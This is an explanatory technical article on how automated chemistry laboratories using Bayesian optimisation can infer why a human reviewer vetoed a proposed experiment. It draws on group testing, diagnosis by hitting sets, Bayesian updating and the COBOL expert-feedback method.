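# Learning from rejected experiments when the reviewer gives no reason

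## What a rejected experiment tells an automated laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots or technicians carry them out, and the software uses the results to make its next choice. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to search through far more recipes than they could try by hand, such as solvents for a battery or conditions for a reaction. In some of these laboratories, a person can refuse a proposed experiment before it is run. This check is useful because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a wrong command to physical equipment can damage it, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

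Rejecting an experiment protects the laboratory, but the program learns only that the chemist rejected it, not why. The right next proposal depends on the reason. If the solvent is dangerous when hot, the program should propose a lower temperature, but that won't help if a colleague needs the salt for another project.

### The approval loop

The people in charge first state an objective, a number that the program should make as large or as small as possible, such as the capacity of a battery after twenty charging cycles. The program ranks the candidate experiments by how much each might improve that number and proposes the top one or few. A person then approves or rejects each proposal. If the person approves, the laboratory runs the experiment and the program adds the measured result to its data. A rejection produces no result, so the system's designer has to decide what the program should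 record instead. In either case, the program then ranks the candidates again.

If the laboratory records nothing about a rejection, its data and ranking stay the same, and the same experiment comes back at the top. Striking the experiment off the list prevents an exact repeat, but a nearly identical one can take its place. According to *Intelligence-enabled smart inhalable biomaterials for chronic inflammatory airway diseases*, a review of inhaled drug carriers, laboratories need human oversight to stop the algorithm from repeatedly proposing infeasible or irrelevant candidates.

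The usual way to rank candidate experiments is *Bayesian optimisation*, which chooses each next experiment using a statistical model of the results so far. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on software agents for self-driving laboratories, describes it as the algorithm of choice for many optimisation tasks in chemistry. The method has two parts, which Yu, Tutunov and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026). A *surrogate model*, commonly a Gaussian process, predicts the outcome of every untried experiment and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It predicts similar outcomes for similar experiments and is least certain where data are scarce. An *acquisition function* then combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a single score. One common choice, expected improvement, is the average amount by which an experiment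 would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. A candidate can therefore score well because the model predicts a good result, or because the prediction is so uncertain that a very good result remains possible. The laboratory runs the top scorer, adds the result, refits the model and scores the remaining candidates again. In *Discovery of novel glycosylation methods using Bayesian optimization* (2025), Faurschou and Pedersen looked for new ways to attach sugars to other molecules. They began with ten random experiments, then ran the program's proposals by hand in batches of five.

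An approval step makes this loop wait for a person. Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2024), in *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?*, call such feedback "blocking" and tested an alternative in which simulated expert preferences arrive at random times and adjust the ranking while experiments continue. That may be enough for a mild preference, but it can't hold back a dangerous experiment, so the loop has to wait for a reviewer who has the power to refuse experiments.

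A person does not have to approve each experiment separately. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a chemist approves the limits of a whole campaign once, including the objective, the instrument method, the number of injections and the samples the agent may use. The agent then chooses each measurement within those limits without further approval. A refusal of a whole campaign could have more causes than a refusal of a single experiment. The system also checks requests automatically before they reach the instrument, and returns a structured error message when a request fails a check. A person's refusal comes with no such message unless someone designs the system to include one.

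### A campaign with invented zeros

*Active learning accelerates electrolyte solvent screening for anode-free lithium metal batteries* (Ma, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which people rejected many of the program's highest-ranked candidates, and it documents what happened after those rejections. The University of Chicago group wanted better solvents for batteries that start with no lithium metal on the negative side, and optimized only for discharge capacity at the twentieth cycle. They averaged four Gaussian-process models to rank a virtual list of a million electrolytes built from 388,013 solvents.

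The researchers could not buy most of the suggested molecules within their budget. So they took the 5,000 highest-ranked molecules (10,000 for two of the seven batches), searched a supplier database for those on sale, and checked the vendors by hand, keeping only molecules that cost less than $1,000 a gram and would arrive in under two weeks. In the first batch, they also rejected six compounds because they presumed from the structures that these would not dissolve the salt, and a seventh because it was a solid.

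The team entered a discharge capacity of zero for those seven so that the program would not suggest such compounds again. When a solvent failed with their preferred salt, LiFSA, they also entered zeros for that solvent with two other salts, without testing either combination. A zero in the data could therefore mean that a cell had failed in testing, that chemists expected it to fail, or that its solvent had failed with a different salt.

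This is defensible as a practical fix. If a solvent can't dissolve the salt, its capacity would be close to zero anyway, and the surrogate model ought to lower its predictions for similar molecules. But a zero misleads the model when the reason for a refusal has nothing to do with performance. Suppose the team had entered a zero for a solvent that cost too much. The model's inputs described the molecules, the mixture and the cycling conditions, but not price, so the zero would have counted as evidence against the molecule's structure and lowered the predictions for cheaper relatives that might have worked well.

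Ma and colleagues describe the zeros only for compounds they expected to be unusable, so they seem to have avoided that mistake. But this meant that the model got no information from a refusal over price. In the seventh batch, only three of the 5,000 top-ranked molecules were for sale. This was presumably partly because the team had already tested many of the molecules it could buy and removed them from the list, but the ranking also did not favour molecules that a laboratory could obtain.

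In *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments*, He et al. also leave refusals out of the basic version of their drug-discovery framework. An expert picks 50 of 100 recommended molecules, and the model learns only from the test results of those 50. He et al. remark that the dropped molecules may still carry information about what the expert prefers.

### What the objective leaves out

In principle, a laboratory could avoid most refusals by writing down everything it cares about beforehand. Yu and colleagues advise people to state constraints such as safety regulations, available resources and feasibility alongside the objective. Ma and colleagues applied several constraints of this kind. They started from about 135 million molecules and removed those with chemical groups that react with lithium metal, then those that a scoring tool rated as extremely hard to synthesise, then mixtures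 with low predicted conductivity. Even so, they could not obtain most of what the program suggested.

Some constraints are hard to write down because they hold only case by case. The Chicago team considered filtering out solvents by melting point but decided against it, since ethylene carbonate, which is solid at room temperature, is widely used in lithium-ion batteries. They then rejected a compound for being solid. I see no inconsistency, because they were judging one compound, and a general filter would have wrongly excluded others. Other constraints change from week to week, like the stock of a reagent, and some seem too obvious to mention until a program proposes something that breaks them. Even a program that fully meets its objective can leave choices open. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes an optimiser that found three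 sets of reaction conditions with 99% yield in 40 experiments, which left the chemists to choose among them on cost and convenience.

What the objective omits falls roughly into four kinds:

- *Scientific value* is what the laboratory would learn from an experiment, as distinct from how good the result would be. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Flash Removal of PFAS from Soil by Human-Guided Bayesian Optimization*, used bursts of electrical heating to clear persistent industrial pollutants from soil, and had an expert score each proposal from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the proposal agreed with what the group already knew from experience, and the group did not run it.
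- *Safety* covers harm to people and equipment. The candidates of Ma and colleagues included mixtures with lithium perchlorate. Perchlorates bring fire and explosion hazards, as *Anode-Free Cell Concepts* notes, and a discharge capacity does not reflect them.
- *Feasibility* is whether the laboratory can do the experiment with the money, time and equipment it has. The two-week delivery limit in Chicago is a plain case.
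- *Strategy* is how an experiment fits the plan for the campaign, or for the laboratory's other work. Ma and colleagues tested the suggested solvents only with LiFSA, partly for that salt's advantages and partly to get through many solvents quickly.

The last of these kept perchlorate mixtures from being tested in the lab. Its stated purpose was to save time on the search, but someone who saw only that pattern might well have guessed that it was a safety rule.

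### Why an approval settles more than a veto

A *veto* is a reviewer's decision to forbid a proposed experiment. A *candidate constraint* is a rule that the reviewer might be applying, given the program's information, and an *applied constraint* is a candidate constraint that the reviewer does apply. The program can usually work out which candidate constraints a proposal breaks, for example by comparing the temperature with the solvent's data sheet or the salt with the stock list. It cannot directly observe which of those constraints the reviewer applies.

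If the reviewer approves a proposal, the program can conclude that the reviewer applies none of the constraints the proposal breaks. If the reviewer vetoes it, the program learns only that at least one of those constraints applies, not which or how many. So the more constraints a proposal breaks, the more the program learns from an approval and the less it learns from a veto.

The *suspect set* contains every candidate constraint that a vetoed experiment breaks and that no approval has yet ruled out. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which of them caused the veto. Machine-learning researchers use the term more broadly, for tracing any outcome back to one of its many possible causes. If the suspect set has only one member, that constraint caused the veto, provided that the program's list of candidates is complete. If the reviewer's actual reason is missing from the list, it may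 be that no constraint in the suspect set caused the veto.

The inference from approvals can also fail, because it assumes that the reviewer noticed what the proposal breaks and was free to refuse it. He et al. gave their experts three buttons: Select, Drop, and Select without satisfaction. The third was for filling the quota of 50 when too few molecules looked promising. A program that treated those reluctant selections as full approvals would wrongly dismiss constraints that the expert cares about.

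### An electrolyte that breaks four constraints

Suppose that a program is searching for battery electrolytes, with discharge capacity as its objective, and proposes an experiment that breaks four candidate constraints:

- A (safety): it heats a flammable solvent to 80 °C.
- B (strategy): it uses a scarce salt that the laboratory has reserved for another project.
- C (feasibility): it needs more hours than are free in the glovebox, the sealed cabinet of inert gas in which chemists handle materials that air would spoil.
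- D (scientific value): it repeats a composition that the laboratory has already measured, at whatever temperature.

The proposal certainly breaks all four, but any one of them might not matter to the reviewer. Chemists like battery solvents to have a high boiling point because, as *Emerging composite electrode architectures based on transition metal oxides* explains, this keeps the vapour pressure low and so helps avoid flammability. Yet dimethyl carbonate, which boils at a low temperature, is a key component of commercial electrolytes, and a reviewer may be content to heat a flammable solvent inside a sealed cell. The other project may have been delayed by a month, which would free the salt. A colleague may be willing to give up a glovebox booking.

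Battery cells made to the same recipe can behave quite differently, so repeating a measurement isn't necessarily wasteful. That weakens D, which otherwise looks like the safest bet of the four. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a lithium-metal campaign that measured selected formulations repeatedly because of this variation. *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media* advises researchers to build controls such as replicates into Bayesian optimisation, which rarely includes them. A reviewer who agrees would count the repeat in the proposal's favour.

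The reviewer and the program can exchange more or less information about the refusal. With a *bare veto*, the reviewer clicks "reject" and adds nothing, so A, B, C and D all stay in the suspect set. With an *explained veto*, the reviewer also gives a reason, by choosing the code "safety" from a list, marking the figure "80 °C" in the proposal, or writing a line of free text. With an *edit*, the reviewer changes the rejected proposal until it is acceptable, for example by replacing 80 °C with 25 °C and approving the rest. With a *follow-up proposal*, the program responds to the refusal. After a bare veto, it might offer the same composition at 25 °C, which no longer breaks A but still breaks B, C and D.

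An edit is one form of *counterfactual correction*, a statement or example of what would have had to differ for the reviewer to approve. It produces a rejected version and an approved one, which form a *contrast pair* if they differ as little as possible. The program has to record the refusal under 80 °C and any later measurements under 25 °C. Faurschou and Pedersen also used quantities and concentrations that did not always match the proposal, because they could not measure out their materials precisely enough, and they fed the actual conditions back to the optimiser.

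## Working out which constraints a bare veto could mean

A bare veto of the electrolyte shows that the reviewer applies at least one of A, B, C and D. The program can often narrow this down by combining the veto with the reviewer's other decisions. The logic is the same as in *group testing*, which the survey *Group Testing* (2019) traces to a scheme for finding syphilis cases in an army with fewer tests. A laboratory mixes blood samples from several soldiers and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, while a positive one shows only that at least one is infected. In a review, the experiment corresponds to the mixture, the constraints it breaks to the soldiers, and a veto to a positive result.

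### Striking out what approvals clear

For an error-free reviewer, the elimination procedure is short:

1. List every candidate constraint that the vetoed experiment breaks.
2. Strike out each one that an approved experiment also broke.
3. Keep the rest as the suspect set.
4. If only one constraint is left, record it as applied.

Each new approval can shrink the suspect sets of old vetoes. The program should therefore store every candidate constraint that each vetoed experiment broke, and repeat the steps whenever the reviewer approves an experiment.

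Suppose the reviewer vetoes the electrolyte, then approves a different experiment. This one also heats a flammable solvent to 80 °C and needs more glovebox hours than are free, but it uses an ordinary salt and a composition that nobody has measured. Because the approved experiment breaks constraints A and C, the program removes both from the suspect set, leaving B (the reserved salt) and D (the repeated composition). Logic alone can't narrow the suspect set further until the reviewer makes another decision.

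The program still has to decide how to treat B and D in the meantime. *Group testing algorithms* (Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson, 2013) compares two rules. The first treats every item as defective unless a test has cleared it, so its only possible mistake is to label a harmless item defective. The second, called "definite defectives", labels an item defective only when every other item in some positive test has been cleared, so its only possible mistake is to miss a defective item. Under the first rule, a laboratory program would avoid both the scarce salt and repeat measurements, and would lose some good experiments. Under the second, it would avoid neither and would probably collect more vetoes.

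The bolder rule did far better in the simulations of Aldridge and colleagues, but only ten of their 500 items were defective. A laboratory's list of candidate constraints is much shorter, and a reviewer probably applies a larger share of it. Also, wrongly avoiding a repeat measurement loses one data point, whereas wrongly dismissing a safety rule leaves only the reviewer to stop a dangerous proposal. It seems sensible to use the cautious rule for safety constraints even if the program uses the bolder one for the rest.

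### Explaining several vetoes together

Suppose the program now proposes a new composition that uses the scarce salt and a solvent the laboratory would have to special-order. The special order is another feasibility constraint, E. The reviewer again vetoes the proposal without giving a reason, and its suspect set is {B, E}. The electrolyte's suspect set is still {B, D}.

Any explanation of both vetoes must include at least one member of each suspect set, or one veto would have no cause. Mathematicians call such a set a *hitting set*. Here B alone is a hitting set, because the reserved salt accounts for both vetoes. D and E together are another, because the reviewer may have vetoed the electrolyte for repeating a measurement and the later proposal because of the special order.

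Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, used hitting sets to find the broken parts of a faulty device. He took a description of how the device should behave and an observation that contradicts it, and derived *conflict sets*, groups of components that cannot all be working. A suspect set is the equivalent for a reviewer, a group of constraints that cannot all be irrelevant. Reiter proved that the possible diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets, where "minimal" means that no component can be left out.

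One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits and gives two wrong outputs. It has the conflict sets {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, which yield three diagnoses: X1 alone, X2 with A2, and X2 with O1. The last two are minimal even though X1 alone is smaller, because removing either gate from the diagnosis would leave a conflict set without a faulty member.

Reiter restricts diagnoses to minimal sets for parsimony, so that they suppose no more faults than the observations require. Extra faults could still be present. The reviewer might apply B, D and E together and issue the same two vetoes. Only an approval can rule a constraint out, so the full set of consistent explanations contains every hitting set that avoids the constraints already cleared.

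The program can always find a hitting set by including every suspect, but finding the smallest one is computationally hard. *Group Testing* shows that this task is equivalent to the classic *set cover* problem. Each constraint "covers" the vetoes whose suspect sets include it, and the program has to cover all the vetoes with as few constraints as possible. Set cover is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case without the running time growing explosively with the size of the problem. The task is hard because a constraint that covers many vetoes may still be a poor choice if covering the rest takes several more constraints. Checking every combination is practical for seven constraints, which have 128 subsets, but thirty constraints have more than a billion.

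One reasonable shortcut is a *greedy* method, which picks the constraint that appears in the most unexplained vetoes, then repeats until it has explained them all. Chvátal showed in 1979 that such a method never picks more than a known multiple of the smallest number of constraints that would explain every veto. For ten vetoes, that multiple is about 2.9. In Aldridge and colleagues' simulations with 500 items, a greedy method came very close to the exact method, which an ordinary optimisation solver could still run. Reiter's algorithm builds explanations from smallest to largest, so a program can also stop once it has all those with, say, one or two constraints.

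A laboratory with a few dozen candidate constraints is therefore unlikely to run out of computing power, but ambiguity is a more serious problem. Siddiqi and Huang note that the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, although only one matches the actual faults. An exact solver would return B for the two vetoes in the example, but the reviewer might be applying D and E.

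### Putting probabilities on the suspects

Elimination treats all the remaining constraints alike, even if some were much more plausible to begin with. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) assigns each component a probability of failure before any measurement, then updates the probabilities of the possible diagnoses as measurements come in. The designer can do the same for a reviewer. Let pᵢ be the probability, before the review, that the reviewer applies constraint i. The designer might estimate it from earlier vetoes that came with reasons or from knowledge of the laboratory.

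Assume that the constraints are independent, so that learning about one does not change the probability of another, and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. The reviewer then approves an experiment only if none of the constraints it breaks applies. The probability of this is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and a veto has the remaining probability:

P(veto) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

If constraint i applies, a veto is certain. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after its effect has occurred, therefore reduces to a single division:

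P(i applies | veto) = pᵢ / P(veto)

For the electrolyte, the assumed priors are 0.4 for A (the heated solvent), 0.2 for B (the reserved salt), 0.2 for C (the glovebox hours) and 0.1 for D (the repeat). The probability of approval is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.346, so the probability of a veto is 0.654. After the veto, the probabilities are 0.61 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.31 for C and 0.15 for D. They add up to more than 1 because several constraints can apply at once, and there is about a one-in-three chance that at least two do.

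The veto has multiplied all four priors by the same factor, about 1.53. A single bare veto always does this under these assumptions, so it cannot change the order of the suspected constraints. A ranks first only because it had the highest prior. If the designer guessed the priors, the ranking is still a guess, however precise the new figures look.

The factor also shrinks as a proposal breaks more constraints. If an experiment breaks a single constraint with a prior of 0.2, a veto raises that constraint's probability to 1. If it breaks twenty such constraints, a veto was almost certain, and each constraint's probability rises only from 0.200 to 0.202.

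### Why a veto can leave the program less certain

*Entropy* measures the program's overall uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For the electrolyte, there are sixteen possible combinations of applied constraints, from none to all four. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over those combinations, where p is the probability of each. It is zero when one combination is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The veto raises the entropy from 2.88 to 2.99 bits, a slight increase in uncertainty about which constraints the reviewer applies.

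This happens because the most likely combination before the veto, with a probability of 0.35, was that none of the four constraints applied. The veto rules out that combination and spreads its probability over the other fifteen, so the remaining possibilities are more evenly balanced.

The review was still informative on average. An approval would have cleared all four constraints and reduced the entropy to zero. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected entropy of 0.654 × 2.99 + 0.346 × 0, or 1.95 bits, which is 0.93 bits less than before the review. A yes-or-no answer can yield at most one bit on average, so the electrolyte was a good choice to submit, even though the veto was the less helpful of the two answers.

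Finding a fault can also make an engineer less certain about the state of a circuit. De Kleer and Williams consider a circuit with five components, each with a 1% chance of failure. Before any measurement, the probability that nothing is broken is 0.951. After one wrong output, three single-component explanations each have a probability of 0.323. The entropy rises from about 0.4 bits to more than 1.5, even though the engineer has learned that the circuit is faulty.

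### Adding the other decisions

The reviewer approved the experiment that breaks A and C, so the probabilities of A and C fall to zero and the veto must be due to B, D or both. The prior probability that at least one of B and D applies is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Dividing by this instead of 0.654 raises the probability of B to 0.71 and of D to 0.36, and the entropy drops from 2.99 to 1.20 bits.

The second veto, with the suspect set {B, E}, changes the suspects' relative probabilities, which a single veto could not do. The short formula is no longer enough, so the program has to add up the prior probabilities of all the combinations of constraints that explain both vetoes, then find the share of that total in which each constraint appears. If E has a prior of 0.2, B rises to 0.93 and E to 0.26. D falls from 0.36 to 0.17, even though the second proposal did not repeat a measurement, because B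 alone can explain both vetoes and there is less need to suppose that D caused the first.

The priors also determine how much to trust the smallest explanation. In the circuit, where parts rarely fail, each additional broken component makes an explanation 99 times less probable, so engineers can usually start with single faults. An additional constraint with a prior of 0.2 makes an explanation only four times less probable, so the smallest explanation is much less reliable for a reviewer with several objections.

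Independence is a convenient assumption, and de Kleer and Williams remark that dropping it would require a great deal of data. But it is doubtful for people, since a reviewer who is strict about heating solvents may be strict about other hazards too. Evidence for one safety rule should then also raise the probability of the others.

### Allowing for reviewer error

Elimination is unreliable when the reviewer makes mistakes, because one careless approval permanently rules out a constraint. Some approvals are also reluctant, like those of the experts in the study by He et al. who had to fill a quota. The definite-defectives rule originally had no version for unreliable tests, which Scarlett (2018) tried to develop in *Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*.

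The probabilistic version needs two more numbers. Let α be the probability that the reviewer vetoes an experiment when none of the constraints it breaks applies, and β the probability that the reviewer approves one when at least one does. If Q is the product of the (1 − pᵢ), the formulas become:

P(veto) = (1 − β)(1 − Q) + αQ

P(i applies | veto) = (1 − β)pᵢ / P(veto)

P(i applies | approval) = βpᵢ / P(approval)

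When α and β are zero, an approval sets the probability of every constraint the experiment breaks to zero, which is ordinary elimination. When β is positive, an approval only lowers those probabilities. The table shows the electrolyte example with no errors and with both error rates at 5%.

| Constraint | Prior | Veto, no errors | Veto and approval, no errors | Veto, 5% errors | Veto and approval, 5% errors |
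|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: heated solvent | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| B: reserved salt | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| C: glovebox hours | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| D: repeat | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The errors have little effect after the veto alone but a considerable effect after the approval. Constraint A still has a 12% probability, because the reviewer may have overlooked the heated solvent in the second experiment. There is also now a 10% chance that none of the four constraints applies and the original veto was a mistake.

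More approvals can make up for the reviewer's unreliability. If the reviewer approved another experiment that broke A and C, the probability of A would fall below 0.01. This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent, which may be wrong. Someone who doesn't realise a solvent is flammable will approve heating it every time, and the program will count each repetition of the same oversight as new evidence.

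### Constraints that always appear together

More reviews won't always reveal which constraint is behind the vetoes, even if the reviewer is perfect. Suppose the scarce salt absorbs moisture, and the recipes that use it are the same ones that need a long session in the glovebox. Each proposal then breaks either both B and C or neither. Every veto and approval affects the two equally, so if they start with the same prior, they will have the same probability at the end of the campaign.

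Group testers call a set of tests *separable* if every possible set of defective items, up to a given size, would produce a different pattern of results. If two sets of items would produce the same pattern, no algorithm can tell them apart from the results. Group testers can often avoid this by deciding which samples to mix. An optimiser has less freedom, because it chooses experiments for their predicted results, and promising experiments often resemble one another. The survey describes a similar restriction in computer networks, where engineers look for faulty links by sending packets. They can't test an arbitrary collection of links, because each packet has to follow a connected path.

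The program can detect this failure before the review by making a table with a row for each proposal and a column for each candidate constraint. If two constraints have identical columns, the reviewer's decisions can't distinguish them. If their columns differ in only one or two rows, telling them apart depends heavily on the reviewer's decisions about those few proposals.

Overlap can also hide an applied constraint even when the columns aren't identical. Aldridge and colleagues call a defective item "masked" if it never appears in a positive test without another defective item. Suppose the reviewer applies both A and B, but the program has proposed the scarce salt only at 80 °C. A explains all those vetoes, so the smallest explanation leaves out B. The program then lowers the temperature, keeps the salt and receives another veto. A veto straight after the program stops violating the constraint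 it inferred is a good reason to suspect masking.

A program doesn't always need to tell two possible constraints apart. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros and Stergiou, 2021) is about programs that learn the rules of a scheduling problem or puzzle by asking a user whether examples are acceptable. In that field, learning is complete when all the rule sets that fit the answers allow the same solutions. If the chemistry makes long glovebox sessions unavoidable with the scarce salt, it doesn't matter which of the two the reviewer objects to. If the program could propose one without the other, the difference does matter, and a well-chosen follow-up experiment would separate them.

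### A reason that is missing from the list

All of this assumes that the reviewer's reason is among the candidates. In constraint acquisition, the candidates form a fixed list called the *bias*, and a "yes" or "no" from the user has the same logical effect as an approval or a veto. Tsouros and Stergiou say the process has "collapsed" if no set of candidates fits all the answers, which happens when the true rules are not all in the bias.

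For a laboratory program, the clearest sign of collapse is a veto with an empty suspect set. This happens when the reviewer refuses an experiment even though earlier approvals have ruled out every candidate constraint it breaks. Tsouros and Stergiou assume that the user answers every question correctly, so the list of candidates must be missing a constraint. In a laboratory, one of the decisions could have been a mistake, or the rules could have changed since the approval. For example, a salt that was free last month may be reserved now. The program should keep the date of each decision so that someone can check whether the rules changed in between.

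A reason missing from the program's list of candidates can go unnoticed for a long time before that point. Suppose the reviewer vetoed the original electrolyte because the supplier had recalled that batch of solvent, and recalls aren't on the list. The program still calculates a probability of 0.61 for A. If later approvals ruled out A, C and D, it would conclude that B was certain. Only an approval of an experiment with the scarce salt would expose the error, and a program that avoids everything that might have caused the veto will never propose one.

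One safeguard is to add an entry for "some unlisted reason" to every proposal. If this entry has a probability of 0.1, A would be at 0.58 after the electrolyte veto and the unlisted reason at 0.15. If approvals then ruled out A, C and D, B would reach 0.71 instead of 1, which would justify some further checking.

In the formulas, this entry affects a single decision in the same way as a chance of a mistaken veto. Over time, however, careless refusals should be scattered across the proposals, whereas a missing constraint will lead to repeated refusals of experiments that have something in common. A program that attributes all unexplained vetoes to carelessness will miss this pattern, so a cluster of unexplained vetoes on similar experiments should prompt someone to look for a new candidate constraint.

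### Objections to a combination

A reviewer may also accept two things separately but refuse them together. Heating the flammable solvent might be fine during the day, and overrunning the glovebox booking might be fine at room temperature, but an experiment that does both could leave hot solvent unattended overnight. If the reviewer approves one experiment that breaks only A and another that breaks only C, the program rules out both constraints. When the reviewer then vetoes an experiment that breaks both, the suspect set is empty.

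This is in a sense a missing reason, since "A and C together" was not on the list. A combination is a plausible explanation if the reviewer has approved experiments that broke the suspects separately but none that broke them together. If the reviewer has already approved an experiment with the same combination, the program needs to look for another reason.

The program can also treat each pair of constraints as a candidate. Approval of an experiment that breaks only A would not clear a pair containing A, because the experiment does not break both constraints. Adding every pair makes the list much longer, since four constraints have six pairs and thirty have 435, and every extra suspect makes a veto harder to interpret. It is probably better to add pairs only where a chemist can see why the combination would matter, or where an empty suspect set suggests that a combination is responsible.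 Standard constraint-acquisition algorithms offer little help because, as Tsouros and Stergiou acknowledge, they do not handle rules of the form "satisfy this constraint or that one", which include "never break both A and C".

Some reviewers may not have separate rules, and may refuse an experiment because several minor drawbacks add up. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) models human preferences about driving this way, as a weighted sum of features that must stay below a threshold. If the electrolyte exceeded such a threshold only because of all four drawbacks together, removing any one of them would make it acceptable, so it would be wrong to single out A as the cause. The paper's algorithm learns the weights from noisy measurements of the sum, but a bare veto shows only that the sum was too high, not by how much.

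## Predicting rejections without knowing the reasons

A program can fit a *rejection model*, which predicts the chance of a veto without representing the reasons separately, and favour experiments that the reviewer will probably approve. The program then doesn't have to work out which constraint caused a veto. It needs no list of candidate constraints, so a reason nobody anticipated can still affect the predictions if it is related to one of the model's inputs. The model can also learn from a reviewer who vetoes experiments when minor drawbacks add up. If two constraints always occur together, failing to tell them apart doesn't make the predictions worse.

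The simplest way to use the model is to multiply each candidate's score by its predicted chance of approval. Suppose the electrolyte at 80 °C has an expected improvement of 8 units and a 20% chance of approval, while a milder recipe has an expected improvement of 3 units and a 90% chance. Their scores become 1.6 and 2.7, so the program proposes the milder recipe.

Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *SEL-BALD*, derive the same kind of rule for a program that requests costly tests, such as biopsies, which a doctor may decline. They store the doctor's decisions separately from the test results, so a refusal improves the model of the doctor without adding an invented result to the medical data. A laboratory that did this would not need to enter zeros as the Chicago group did. Early predictions of approval are based on few decisions, so Gao and colleagues also add a bonus for requests whose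 approval is hard to predict, which shrinks as the predictions become more certain.

### How COBOL uses an expert's yes or no

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, treat rejections as advice that may be wrong. In their method, called COBOL, an expert labels a proposed experiment "accept" if it seems worth running and "reject" if it doesn't. COBOL assumes that the labels come from a hidden function g, which has a value for every possible experiment x:

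P(reject x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

If g is 0, the expert is equally likely to accept or reject. If g is 2, the chance of rejection is 88%, and if g is −3, it is 5%. Each label is a noisy reading of g, because an expert might label a hard-to-judge experiment differently on another occasion.

COBOL keeps every sufficiently smooth estimate of g that explains the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. The lowest and highest values of these estimates at a given experiment bound an interval, which is wide where the expert has given few relevant labels.

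The method also fits a Gaussian process to the measured results, as ordinary Bayesian optimisation does. It looks for the lowest value of the objective, so a laboratory that wants high conductivity would minimise its negative. Each round has four steps:

1. The program finds the *plain candidate*, the experiment with the lowest plausible value of the objective, ignoring the expert.
2. It finds an *advised candidate* by adding λ times the lowest plausible value of g to each experiment's score and choosing the lowest total. The weight λ sets how strongly the expert's opinion counts.
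3. It checks whether the advised candidate could still match the best result that the model can already count on, and whether the plain candidate's result is at most three times as uncertain as the advised candidate's. If either check fails, it runs the plain candidate without asking the expert.
4. If both checks succeed and the interval for g is wide, it asks the expert about the advised candidate. After a "reject", it updates g and looks for new candidates. After an "accept", it runs the experiment. If the interval is already narrow, it runs the experiment without asking.

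The program also adjusts λ as it runs. If even the lowest plausible value of g is positive, the expert will probably reject the advised candidate, so the program raises λ. Otherwise it lowers λ, though never below zero.

Because of the uncertainty check in step 3, bad advice can delay a good experiment but can't block it permanently. Each experiment in the region the expert prefers makes the results there more predictable. If the program keeps returning to that region, the plain candidate elsewhere eventually becomes more than three times as uncertain, and the program tries it.

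This is also why a laboratory can't use COBOL unchanged to enforce vetoes. When the program rates the advice as unreliable, it runs the plain candidate without asking the expert. That makes sense if the expert has misjudged how well an electrolyte conducts, but not if the expert objects to heating a flammable solvent. Xu and colleagues don't treat the expert's belief as a constraint, because experts can be wrong. They contrast this with *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation* (A V, Rana and colleagues, 2022), where the optimiser has to follow the expert's advice whether it is good or bad.

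A laboratory could also send the plain candidates to the reviewer. The reviewer could then block the best experiment throughout the campaign, which COBOL's guarantee against bad advice doesn't account for. But if that experiment is dangerous, missing its result isn't a failure of the optimiser. It would be fairer to compare the program's results with the best experiment the laboratory permits.

### What the two guarantees promise

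The *no-harm guarantee* concerns *regret*, the gap between an experiment's true value and the best value available. Xu and colleagues prove that the cumulative regret, the sum of these gaps over n experiments, is at most of the order of γ√n, where γ measures how much n experiments could reveal about the objective. This limit holds even if the expert is deliberately misleading, and the plain optimiser has a limit of the same order.

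"The same order" allows for a constant multiple, which grows with the uncertainty ratio the program tolerates in step 3. So a campaign of forty experiments may still do worse with bad advice than without it, but the guarantee means that the harm won't keep growing relative to what the plain optimiser would have achieved.

The *handover guarantee* is that the number of expert labels grows more slowly than the number of rounds (sublinearly), so the share of rounds that need the expert approaches zero. The upper limit on the number of labels depends on the *kernel*, the formula the model uses to estimate how similar the results of two experiments will be. For a common smooth kernel and d adjustable variables, the limit after T rounds is on the order of (log T)^(3(d + 1)).

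With three variables, the power is 12, and for 200 rounds the expression comes to about 490 million. The proof therefore shows that the questions eventually become rare, but it gives no useful limit on how many there will be in a campaign of realistic length. For the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the proof also requires a smoothness setting above 6 with two variables and above about 10.7 with three, whereas common settings are 1.5 and 2.5. Evidence that COBOL saves the expert work in practice has to come from experiments.

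Both guarantees hold with a high probability that the user chooses, under these assumptions:

- The possible experiments lie within fixed limits.
- The objective and g are smooth, and their size is bounded.
- The measurement errors are random and rarely very large.
- The labels all come from one g, which does not change.

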